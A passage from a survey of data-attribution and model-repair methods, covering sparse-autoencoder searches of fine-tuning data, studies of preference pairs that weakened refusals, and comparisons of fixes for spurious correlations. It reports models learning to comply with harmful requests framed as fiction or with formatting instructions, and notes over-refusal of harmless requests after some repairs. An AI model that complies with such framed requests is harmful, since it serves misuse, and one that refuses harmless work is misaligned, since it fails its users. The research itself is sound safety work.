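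If the training set is instead just 1, 2, 3 and 10, which also averages 4, the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by −1.5. That is impossible because the loss is only 0.5 and can't go below zero. Removing the 10 actually moves the guess to 2 and leaves the loss unchanged. The formula assumes that a small change to the training data causes a small change in the model. That assumption can fail when developers remove thousands of related examples.

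Large networks cause further problems. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, but theirs isn't bowl-shaped, and training often stops early. In nearly flat directions, a small error in H becomes a large error in H⁻¹. Practitioners usually add a constant to H to prevent this, but their choice of constant can affect the ranking of examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so they also have to approximate it. Even if the approximation takes little compute, they still need a gradient for every training example.

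### How a sparse autoencoder turns text into features

Influence functions produce a list of examples, and someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. Sparse autoencoders can help with this because they describe text in terms of properties that people can often name. They work as follows:

1. Run text through a language model and record its activations at one layer. There is one set of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
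2. Convert each set of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values: a = σ(W₁x + b₁). Here W₁ is a table of learned weights, b₁ is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero.
3. Try to rebuild the original activations from the features: x̂ = W₂a + b₂.
4. Adjust the weights and offsets so that x̂ is as close as possible to x while only a few features are active at a time.
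5. Give another language model some phrases that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it for a label.

For example, the autoencoder might split the activations (2, 1, 3) into 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1). If the first pattern appears in French text and the second in questions, this split represents the token as strongly French and part of a question.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, described a whole document by taking the highest value each feature reached on any token. The model that processes the text doesn't have to be the one that generated it, so a single autoencoder can analyse training data from any source. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the extra computation at a few percent of that needed to run a model with 8 billion parameters.

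### Why Tulu 3 hoped its answers were correct

Jiang and colleagues used this method to look for accidental patterns in the fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, an open language model. They looked for features that appeared together far more often than chance would predict. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is 0 for two unrelated features and 1 for two that always occur together:

ln[p(both) / (p(first) × p(second))] ÷ −ln p(both)

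If one feature appears in 2% of prompts, another in 2% of responses, and both in 1% of examples, the score is 3.22 ÷ 4.61 = 0.70. Many high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" with "pet", so the researchers dropped pairs whose labels had similar meanings.

In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response. The researchers read these examples and found maths problems whose answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The original instructions for generating this data included the phrase in the answer format, but it is unclear whether Tulu 3's developers wanted the model to learn it.

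Jiang and colleagues tested this by writing new prompts that varied five properties of the original problems. Tulu 3 tended to add the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It did so even for some coding questions, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had different post-training, never did.

A language model that read the same data in batches and listed correlations did not find this one. In another test, the researchers planted patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in 10 of 1,000 documents. The model found them in some runs but missed them when the researchers shuffled the documents. A search for frequently repeated sentences might have found "I hope it is correct" more easily than either method, since the wording was always the same.

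### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

The Tulu 3 study began with data that a model had already learned from. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of a preference dataset before training on it. Most of their experiments used Dolci and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their autoencoder had about 65,000 features, too many to examine individually, and several often described parts of the same behaviour. They therefore looked for clusters of features:

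1. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 clusters.
2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by which clusters appear in either response, ignoring which response won.
3. For each pair and cluster, count the features found only in the preferred response, subtract those found only in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the cluster. With 8 features on one side, 2 on the other and 20 in the cluster, the score is 0.3.
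4. Compare the average score inside each group with the average everywhere else. If these are 0.3 and 0.05, the difference is 0.25, so the preferred responses in this group favour the concept unusually strongly.
5. Keep the result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data, then show it to a person with examples and a label written by a language model.

Ignoring which response won in step 2 prevents a circular result. Grouping pairs by what distinguished the winners would have guaranteed finding groups with such a distinction. The comparison in step 4 removes effects present across the whole dataset, such as preferred responses containing more features because they are longer.

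A second version of the search starts from the prompt. It can find, for example, that preferred answers to physics questions flatter the user even if preferred answers in general do not.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The first version's predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents this figure as the accuracy with which the company can predict what behaviours a model will learn.

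The R² of 0.9 measures how well the difference between preferred and rejected responses on each cluster of features predicted the change in that cluster in the model's answers. The prompts came from Dolci itself, and both the predictions and the outcomes were measured with the same kind of feature. The result therefore doesn't mean that 90% of predicted behaviours appeared, or that the predictions would be as good for other users' questions. Preference training is designed to make responses more like the preferred ones, so some agreement is unsurprising. Simple word counts might also predict much of the change.

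The version that starts from the prompt had an R² of 0.58. Developers would need this version to find rare problems, and many of its prompt clusters covered only about 0.1% of the data.

### Explaining away an unwanted concept

Once developers find a pattern they don't want, they have to stop the model from learning it without losing the useful lessons in the same data. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with rewards. Developers want answers with a high reward r, but they also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The best possible model under these two aims is

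new probability of answer y to prompt x ∝ old probability × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is called an exponential tilt, because it shifts probability from low-reward answers to high-reward ones.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. One is clearer, which adds 0.5 to its reward, and also has emojis, which happen to add 1. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of this answer become e^(1.5/0.5) = 20 to 1, or 95%. If the developers remove the emojis' contribution, the odds are e^(0.5/0.5) = 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The model still learns to prefer the clearer answer, but no longer gets anything extra for emojis. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining away a concept, and they compare four ways to do it:

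- **Activation steering** pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training. The model already produces the concept because of the push, so it has less reason to learn it. Developers remove the push afterwards.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward. The score can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.
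- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction such as "use emojis liberally" to the training prompts. The model can attribute the emojis to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
- **Data filtering** removes the examples, or just the words, that carry the concept.

The calculation assumes that concepts are independent, which they often aren't. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model usually used other formatting less too, including tables and emojis. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects, but they also reduced the targeted habit less. A likely reason is that the autoencoder had split bold text into several narrower features and the intervention used only one.

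The researchers tested the four methods against a known answer by planting five traits, one at a time, in about 5% of the data for both stages of post-training. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of mostly maths and reasoning problems. All four methods made the traits less common, although removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which affect a whole answer.

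The researchers built their detectors for this experiment from examples written to show each trait, so the experiment tested whether the methods could remove a known trait. Goodfire said in its announcement that the search also identified the goblins, but the paper's results on planted traits cover only removal.

### Preference data that weakened refusals

The most important discovery in Dolci was a set of pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. The researchers predicted that training on Dolci would make models less safe, then confirmed this on standard safety tests.

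They also tried to repair the damage. In the table, the first figure is the rate of harmful responses, and the second is how often the model answered harmless requests written to look suspicious. The largest model used Tulu 3's preference data instead of Dolci.

| Model | Before preference training | After | After, with 5% of pairs removed | After, with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 89% | 21.7% / 99% | 15.6% / 96% | 4.0% / 84% |
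| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 90% | 13.2% / 98% | 5.8% / 93% | 1.4% / 80% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 98% | 3.4% / 96% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88% | 19.7% / 98% | 5.0% / 94% | 0.3% / 86% |

Preference training made all four models more harmful but also more willing to answer harmless questions. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before preference training. Removing 5% of the training pairs reduced harmful responses less but kept more of the gain in helpfulness. Both methods preserved most of the improvement in general ability. For the two smaller models, the researchers reported the best of several settings, so those results may be slightly overstated.

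Reward shaping can go further than filtering because it changes how much the model learns from each remaining pair. These models used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for a pair, with reward shaping added, is

−ln σ(margin + offset)

where the margin measures how far the model has already moved towards the preferred response, and σ here turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When both terms are zero, the pair pulls on the model with a strength of 0.5. If compliance beat refusal, the developers can add an offset of 2, which cuts the pull to 0.12. If refusal won, they subtract 2, which raises it to 0.88. The model then learns more about refusing than it would have from the original data.

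The researchers first steered the model towards compliance while it learned from preferred responses, hoping it would compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. Instead, this weakened the model's internal direction for refusal, so later steering had less effect. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better. In the 70B model, harmful responses fell to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the original approach. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from these experiments.

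They had much less success with four narrow behaviours that the search also uncovered. Each test had 100 prompts, and lower is better throughout.

| Behaviour | Before preference training | After | Best fix based on interpretability | Simple text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 399 | 354 |
| Typical features of a crude kind of fan fiction (score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
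| Naming the test a question came from | 8% | 25% | 23% | Not tried |
| Praising users who ask dubious physics questions (score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Not tried |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Deleting pairs whose preferred response contained a web address reduced them most, but someone had to know about the links to write that filter. The fan fiction, in which characters pass gas beside a pond and kill the fish, is an even better example of a problem nobody would have thought to test for. So for these narrow behaviours, the search was more useful for finding problems than for fixing them.

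### Starting from the behaviour and working backwards

Developers who already know about a behaviour can search for its source directly. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before preference training, the model refused these requests.

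1. Collect 150 such prompts for which the model refused before preference training and complied afterwards.
2. Pass both answers through the earlier version of the model and average the activations for each. Subtract the refusal's activations from the compliant answer's, then average the differences over all the prompts. The result is a vector for the change in behaviour.
3. For every pair in the training data, subtract the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's in the same way.
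4. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity with the behaviour vector. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

In the highest-ranked pairs, which had similarities of almost 0.6, the preferred response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected response refused. To test whether such pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the data and repeated the preference training. They then measured harmful responses to 120 prompts from real conversations.

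| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data | 63% |
| Swap "preferred" and "rejected" on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses | 84% |

Retraining the model on the changed data gives stronger evidence of cause than a similarity score or an influence estimate alone. Swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs, which suggests that many pairs had the wrong response marked as preferred. However, swapping the labels also slightly lowered the model's score on maths problems, while removing the pairs did not.

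Not every refusal in the data is correct, though. In one of the pairs that most strongly opposed the behaviour, the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Developers who favour all refusals could end up with a model that rejects harmless requests. In this experiment, filtering did not make the model worse on a standard test of such over-refusal.

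The researchers compared their ranking with those from a language model that scored how toxic each response was and from LESS, which approximates influence functions with gradients. The probe achieved the largest reduction overall, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe (excluding the cost of building it), $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model.

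Goodfire also tried to discover behaviours without specifying one in advance, by grouping test prompts and training pairs that had similar vectors. This revealed a general increase in compliance with harmful requests, but Goodfire does not claim that it would have identified the role of formatting instructions.

### Following a fault back through data preparation

The best result in that study came from knowing which model had written each response. In other projects, the fault may lie in how developers cleaned or combined the data before training. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records these steps and links them to a model's predictions.

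A user starts with a suspicious prediction, and PROXAI finds the training examples that most influenced it, using influence functions or TracIn, which compares gradients saved at several points during training. PROXAI can also rank input features with SHAP. The user then traces chosen rows, columns or individual values back through a graph of every operation that produced them, inspects the code and tests a correction.

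This could help with the false ages that most data scientists missed in the study by Kaur and colleagues. An explanation could point to age, and the record would show which step had inserted the false values. PROXAI depends on that record, which a team that downloads a finished dataset often won't have.

### Independent evidence and simpler methods

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and is building its predictive method into a platform called Silico, so it has a financial interest in these results. Ai2 (2026) described the Dolci findings in an article that September but did not repeat Goodfire's experiments. In two studies of different datasets, Goodfire found preference data that weakened refusals. This makes the finding more credible but is not independent confirmation.

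Other researchers can check the work because Dolci and the OLMo models are public, but they will first have to settle some details that the paper reports inconsistently. The main text of *Anatomy of Post-Training* says that the autoencoder took its input from layer 24 of the model and was trained partly on a web collection called FineWeb, while the appendix gives layer 20 and a different collection, the Pile.

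Researchers outside Goodfire have tested whether sparse autoencoders are better than simpler methods at a related task, describing how two models differ. Jiang and colleagues had reported that their autoencoder found larger differences than a language model did, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and found that the two methods performed about equally well.

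Both methods revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the language-model method showed that this model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. The autoencoder's descriptions were often too literal to be useful. For example, one listed more vertical bars and hyphens where the language model's description listed more tables. Neither method revealed that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because this assumption rarely showed in the answers that Kempf and colleagues collected.

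Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results as classifiers. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that some favourable studies compared them with a weak alternative, a classifier that used the model's activations only at the last token. When another study changed the simpler classifier to combine activations from the whole text, the autoencoder's apparent advantage shrank.

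Features can also change meaning when the data change. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. They add that autoencoders may help find mislabelled examples but often fail to detect spurious cues in data unlike their training data. This failure is a serious weakness in a debugging tool, because developers most need help with unfamiliar cases.

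Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, can be reproduced by other researchers, and predict something new. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because two trained on the same data can learn different features.

The prediction that Dolci would weaken refusals does well on two of these standards, because the researchers made it before training and the safety tests could have contradicted it. Reproducibility is still an open question. A useful test would be to repeat the search with a second, separately trained autoencoder and see whether it picks out the same preference pairs.

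## Comparisons of methods for correcting a faulty model

Methods for repairing a model that relies on a spurious cue need different information, such as which pictures contain the cue, where the cue is in each picture, or the correct labels for new pictures. Researchers who compare these methods must decide how much of this information to give each one, and the ranking can depend on that choice.

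### Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

The simplest repair is to collect more examples in which the cue and the label disagree, such as waterbirds on land, and retrain the model. If no new examples are available, developers can discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In Waterbirds, this would leave only 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that uses all the data for most of the training. They call it deep feature reweighting (DFR):

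1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Assemble a small dataset in which every group has the same number of examples, preferably ones that were not in the training data.
3. Discard the network's last layer, which turns its features into an answer, and freeze the other layers.
4. Train a new last layer on the balanced data.

Suppose the earlier layers measure both how much water is in the picture and how much the bird looks like a duck. Ordinary training gives the water measurement a large weight. In the balanced data, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and the new last layer has to rely on the measurement of the bird.

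This works only if the earlier layers have learned the genuine cue. To test this, the researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% on pictures with a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, even though its predictions depended mostly on the background.

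They also revisited the pictures that Shah and colleagues had used, with a digit stacked above a car or truck. A new last layer could recover the genuine cue almost completely when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not when it always matched. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

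### Penalising attention to the wrong region

If people can mark where the spurious cue is, developers can train the model to ignore that region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × sum over marked pixels of (gradient)²

The penalty squares the gradient of the model's predicted log-probabilities with respect to each marked pixel and multiplies the result by λ. A marked pixel with a gradient of 3 therefore adds 9λ to the loss, and one that has no effect on the output adds nothing.

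The researchers tested this method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network reached about 96% on the test pictures, the same as when it was trained on normal digits.

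One variant doesn't require anyone to mark pixels. It trains a model, finds the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains a second model with a penalty for relying on those pixels. Repeating this produces several models that use different cues. An expert then has to choose among them, because the method doesn't identify which model is right. On the digits, the second model already recovered the normal accuracy, but later models can rely on the squares again.

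Both versions work only when the cue is in a specific part of the image. If a whole X-ray is slightly too bright, marking the affected pixels means marking the entire image, including the bones.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that work on concept vectors instead of pixels. Developers compute the cue's concept vector and then reduce the influence of that direction on the model's answers. The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces each input's component along that direction with the average component of inputs without the cue:

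new activations = a − (a · v)v + (z · v)v

Here a is the input's activations, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and z is the average activations without the cue. If a is (3, 4) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the component of a along v is 5. If z's component along v is 1, the method subtracts 4v from a, which gives (0.6, 0.8). Every input then has the same amount of the cue, so later layers can't use it to tell inputs apart.

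Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced another version, RR-ClArC. It leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the layers after them with a penalty:

loss = usual loss + λ × (gradient with respect to the activations · v)²

The penalty is zero when a small step along the concept vector doesn't change the output. Developers can apply it to a single class. For example, a timestamp shouldn't affect whether a model recognises a fish, but the model may need similar features to recognise a digital clock. P-ClArC removes the concept for every class, and in the researchers' tests it reduced accuracy on classes such as clocks.

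Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on three networks and four datasets, using test pictures that contained the spurious cue. RR-ClArC had or tied for the highest accuracy in all 12 combinations. On pictures without the cue, it lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points. In one experiment, where the cue was extra brightness in hand X-rays, a standard network's accuracy fell from 78.8% on normal X-rays to 49.8% on brightened ones. The pixel penalty didn't help, while RR-ClArC raised accuracy on the brightened X-rays to 77.7%.

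P-ClArC needs less computation but can greatly reduce accuracy. On skin lesions, it lowered one network's accuracy on clean pictures from 84.2% to 19.7%, possibly because the direction it removed also carried information about the disease. The way developers calculate the concept vector also matters. They usually use the weights of a classifier trained to detect the cue, but in one network these had a similarity of less than 0.6 to the true direction. A vector based on how the activations vary with the cue had a similarity of more than 0.9.

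### Adding pictures that a teacher has checked

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates examples that the training data lack. Bender, Anders and colleagues (*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, 2023) developed it while working on a model that classified ovarian follicles, which contain egg cells. A follicle's stage depends on its layers of cells. Attribution maps suggested that the model was not using these layers but didn't show what it was using instead. In the counterfactual images that the researchers generated, the follicles changed in size, which suggested that the model was using size.

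The method turns such pictures into training data:

1. Train an image generator on the available data.
2. Use it to make small, realistic changes to each picture until the model changes its answer.
3. Ask a teacher, such as a pathologist, whether the correct answer has changed too.
4. If it hasn't, add the new picture to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged dataset.

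Suppose a model detects smiles partly from a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. To make the model answer "smiling", the generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher sees that the person is not smiling, so the picture becomes an example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, which was rare in the original data. CFKD can also create examples of a group that was absent from the original data, which DFR and Group DRO cannot do.

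### Switching off features in a language model

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced a related repair for language models called SHIFT. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect a classifier's answers. A person reads text that activates each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. SHIFT then sets the irrelevant features to zero.

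SHIFT was tested on a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier had mainly learned to detect gender. Switching off the features related to gender made the classifier rely much more on profession, and retraining it afterwards helped further. SHIFT needs no balanced data, but it can remove only features that the autoencoder has isolated and a person recognises as irrelevant.

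### Five repairs on nine small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on five yes-or-no image tasks.

| Task | Question | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour tint from the hospital's equipment |
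| Follicles | Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four tasks, they made two datasets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the symmetric version, the cue pointed to the right answer in 98% of the images in each class, leaving two rare groups of eight training images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue was uninformative within one class, and only the other class had a rare group of eight. The follicle dataset of 1,507 images kept its natural imbalance.

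Before any repair, seven of the nine models classified every training image correctly. On the test images, four of the nine had a worst-group accuracy below 10%. The next table gives each method's average group accuracy, followed by its worst-group accuracy, in percent. All methods except CFKD had the correct group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
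| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
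| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
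| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second-best on two. Across all nine, its mean was 84.1%, compared with 64.7% for the uncorrected models, 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO and 68.8% for DFR. Its lead was less clear in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on only four datasets.

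On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR had the highest average accuracy, narrowly ahead of P-ClArC, while Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated tissue images but couldn't work out what had gone wrong, because they had no way to know what a correct counterfactual should look like. Other developers without medical training would have the same problem.

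The results also depend on somebody having labelled the groups. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct labels with ones from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, the labels were too poor to use on four of the nine datasets. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which was worse than leaving the model uncorrected. CFKD avoids this problem because it needs no group labels.

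### How fair was the comparison?

The study is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender is the first author of the paper that introduced it, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) wrote a longer paper on the method, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. CFKD's scores on the four symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the later paper does not add a second measurement for them. DFR's scores changed from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17 and from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles, so how researchers apply a method can evidently matter as much as which method they choose.

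CFKD also had help that would not normally be available, from a teacher model trained on data without the spurious correlation. In the 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues themselves call such a teacher unsuitable for real use, because developers with unbiased data should train their model on that data instead. Delzer and Bender use the teacher as a stand-in for a human expert. But they generated four altered versions of each image, so a real expert might have to judge 4,000 pairs for a dataset of 1,000 images.

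There is some evidence that people can act as the teacher. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher also improved a model on Squares, though less than the artificial one did. When the teacher answered at random, the model's accuracy fell to chance, so the extra pictures alone did not cause the improvement. However, Squares is very easy for people, and this experiment used a weaker spurious correlation than the main comparison.

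CFKD also improved accuracy when the researchers removed the planted correlation altogether. They suggest it corrected the model's reliance on other cues they didn't know about. Alternatively, the teacher may have passed on general knowledge from its better training data, in which case some of CFKD's advantage has little to do with finding shortcuts.

DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because on eight of the nine datasets it had only 32 images for retraining, all of which the network had already seen. In most cases, the network classified them perfectly before the repair, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend new images and a fresh last layer, whereas Delzer and Bender adjusted the existing layer. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came within 1.2 percentage points of CFKD. The test set was so small that one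 or two pictures from a rare group could account for this difference. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing training images probably weakened DFR, but they wanted every method to start with the same model and data.

The fairest comparison is between P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Group DRO, which all had the same images and group labels. The two ClArC methods did better on average, so concept vectors seem to help when examples are scarce. But the ClArC methods still had a much larger hyperparameter search than Group DRO. The experiments also covered only one small network architecture and one known cue at a time.

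### Benchmarks where simple methods do well

The simple repairs look much better with more data. Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training after discarding examples until the groups are the same size. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
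|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | Not listed |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The result for balanced subsets comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that careful balancing can compete with more complex methods. Balancing beats Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA and achieves most of Group DRO's improvement there, but it helps much less on MultiNLI. DFR is close to Group DRO on all four datasets, although it needs group labels only for a small validation set. In these experiments, the networks started from pretrained models and the validation sets contained many examples from the rare groups. DFR had neither advantage in Delzer and Bender's study.

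Other comparisons are less favourable to specialised methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods meant to help image models cope with new sources of data, and found that none clearly beat ordinary training when all were tuned with equal care. *Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they improved on ordinary training for some types of shift but not others. A method designed to stop a model relying on spurious cues may therefore not improve its performance on a group that is merely rare in the training data.

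The choice of method matters most when developers don't know the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues propose a repair for this situation called MARLA:

1. Run a trained model on examples it hasn't seen, and give each one a weight of exp(γ × (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.
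2. Find the few directions in the model's activations along which the heavily weighted examples vary most.
3. Learn a correction to the model's output that depends only on those directions.

Without any group information, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on records of patients with acute heart disease, where several established methods did worse than ordinary training. Developers usually choose the settings for one of those methods, Just Train Twice, using a validation set with group labels, although the method is often described as needing none.

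### Repairs that harm some groups

Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate. *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyses this effect in overparameterised linear models, which can fit their training data perfectly with many different sets of weights. Without the spurious feature, the model has to put more weight on other features, some of which may also have matched the label only by chance. Accuracy then falls for groups in which those features are misleading.

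They proved that this can happen even when the spurious feature is equally common in every class, and found similar effects in neural networks. A repair can also make a model more vulnerable to a second spurious cue. After a repair, developers therefore need to measure the model's performance on every group they can identify, including those that had no problem before.

In Delzer and Bender's results on symmetric Blond, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. They counted this as an improvement because they had chosen the average as their main measure, but a hospital worried about one group of patients might reasonably disagree.

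### Repairing larger pretrained models

Large models are pretrained on more varied data, so they might depend less on shortcuts in a small dataset. In 2025, Bender and colleagues tested this with UNI, a large general-purpose model for pathology images, on symmetric Camelyon17. They either fine-tuned UNI on the biased images or froze it and trained only a new last layer. The table gives average group accuracy.

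| Model | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, frozen | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

Before the repairs, UNI was more accurate than the small network, but it still relied partly on the hospital's colour tint. Fine-tuning UNI on biased images gave slightly worse results than leaving it frozen. The repairs helped UNI less than the small network, which was more accurate than either version of UNI after CFKD. Bender and colleagues give no margins of error, and DFR's score for the small network later changed by almost nine points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

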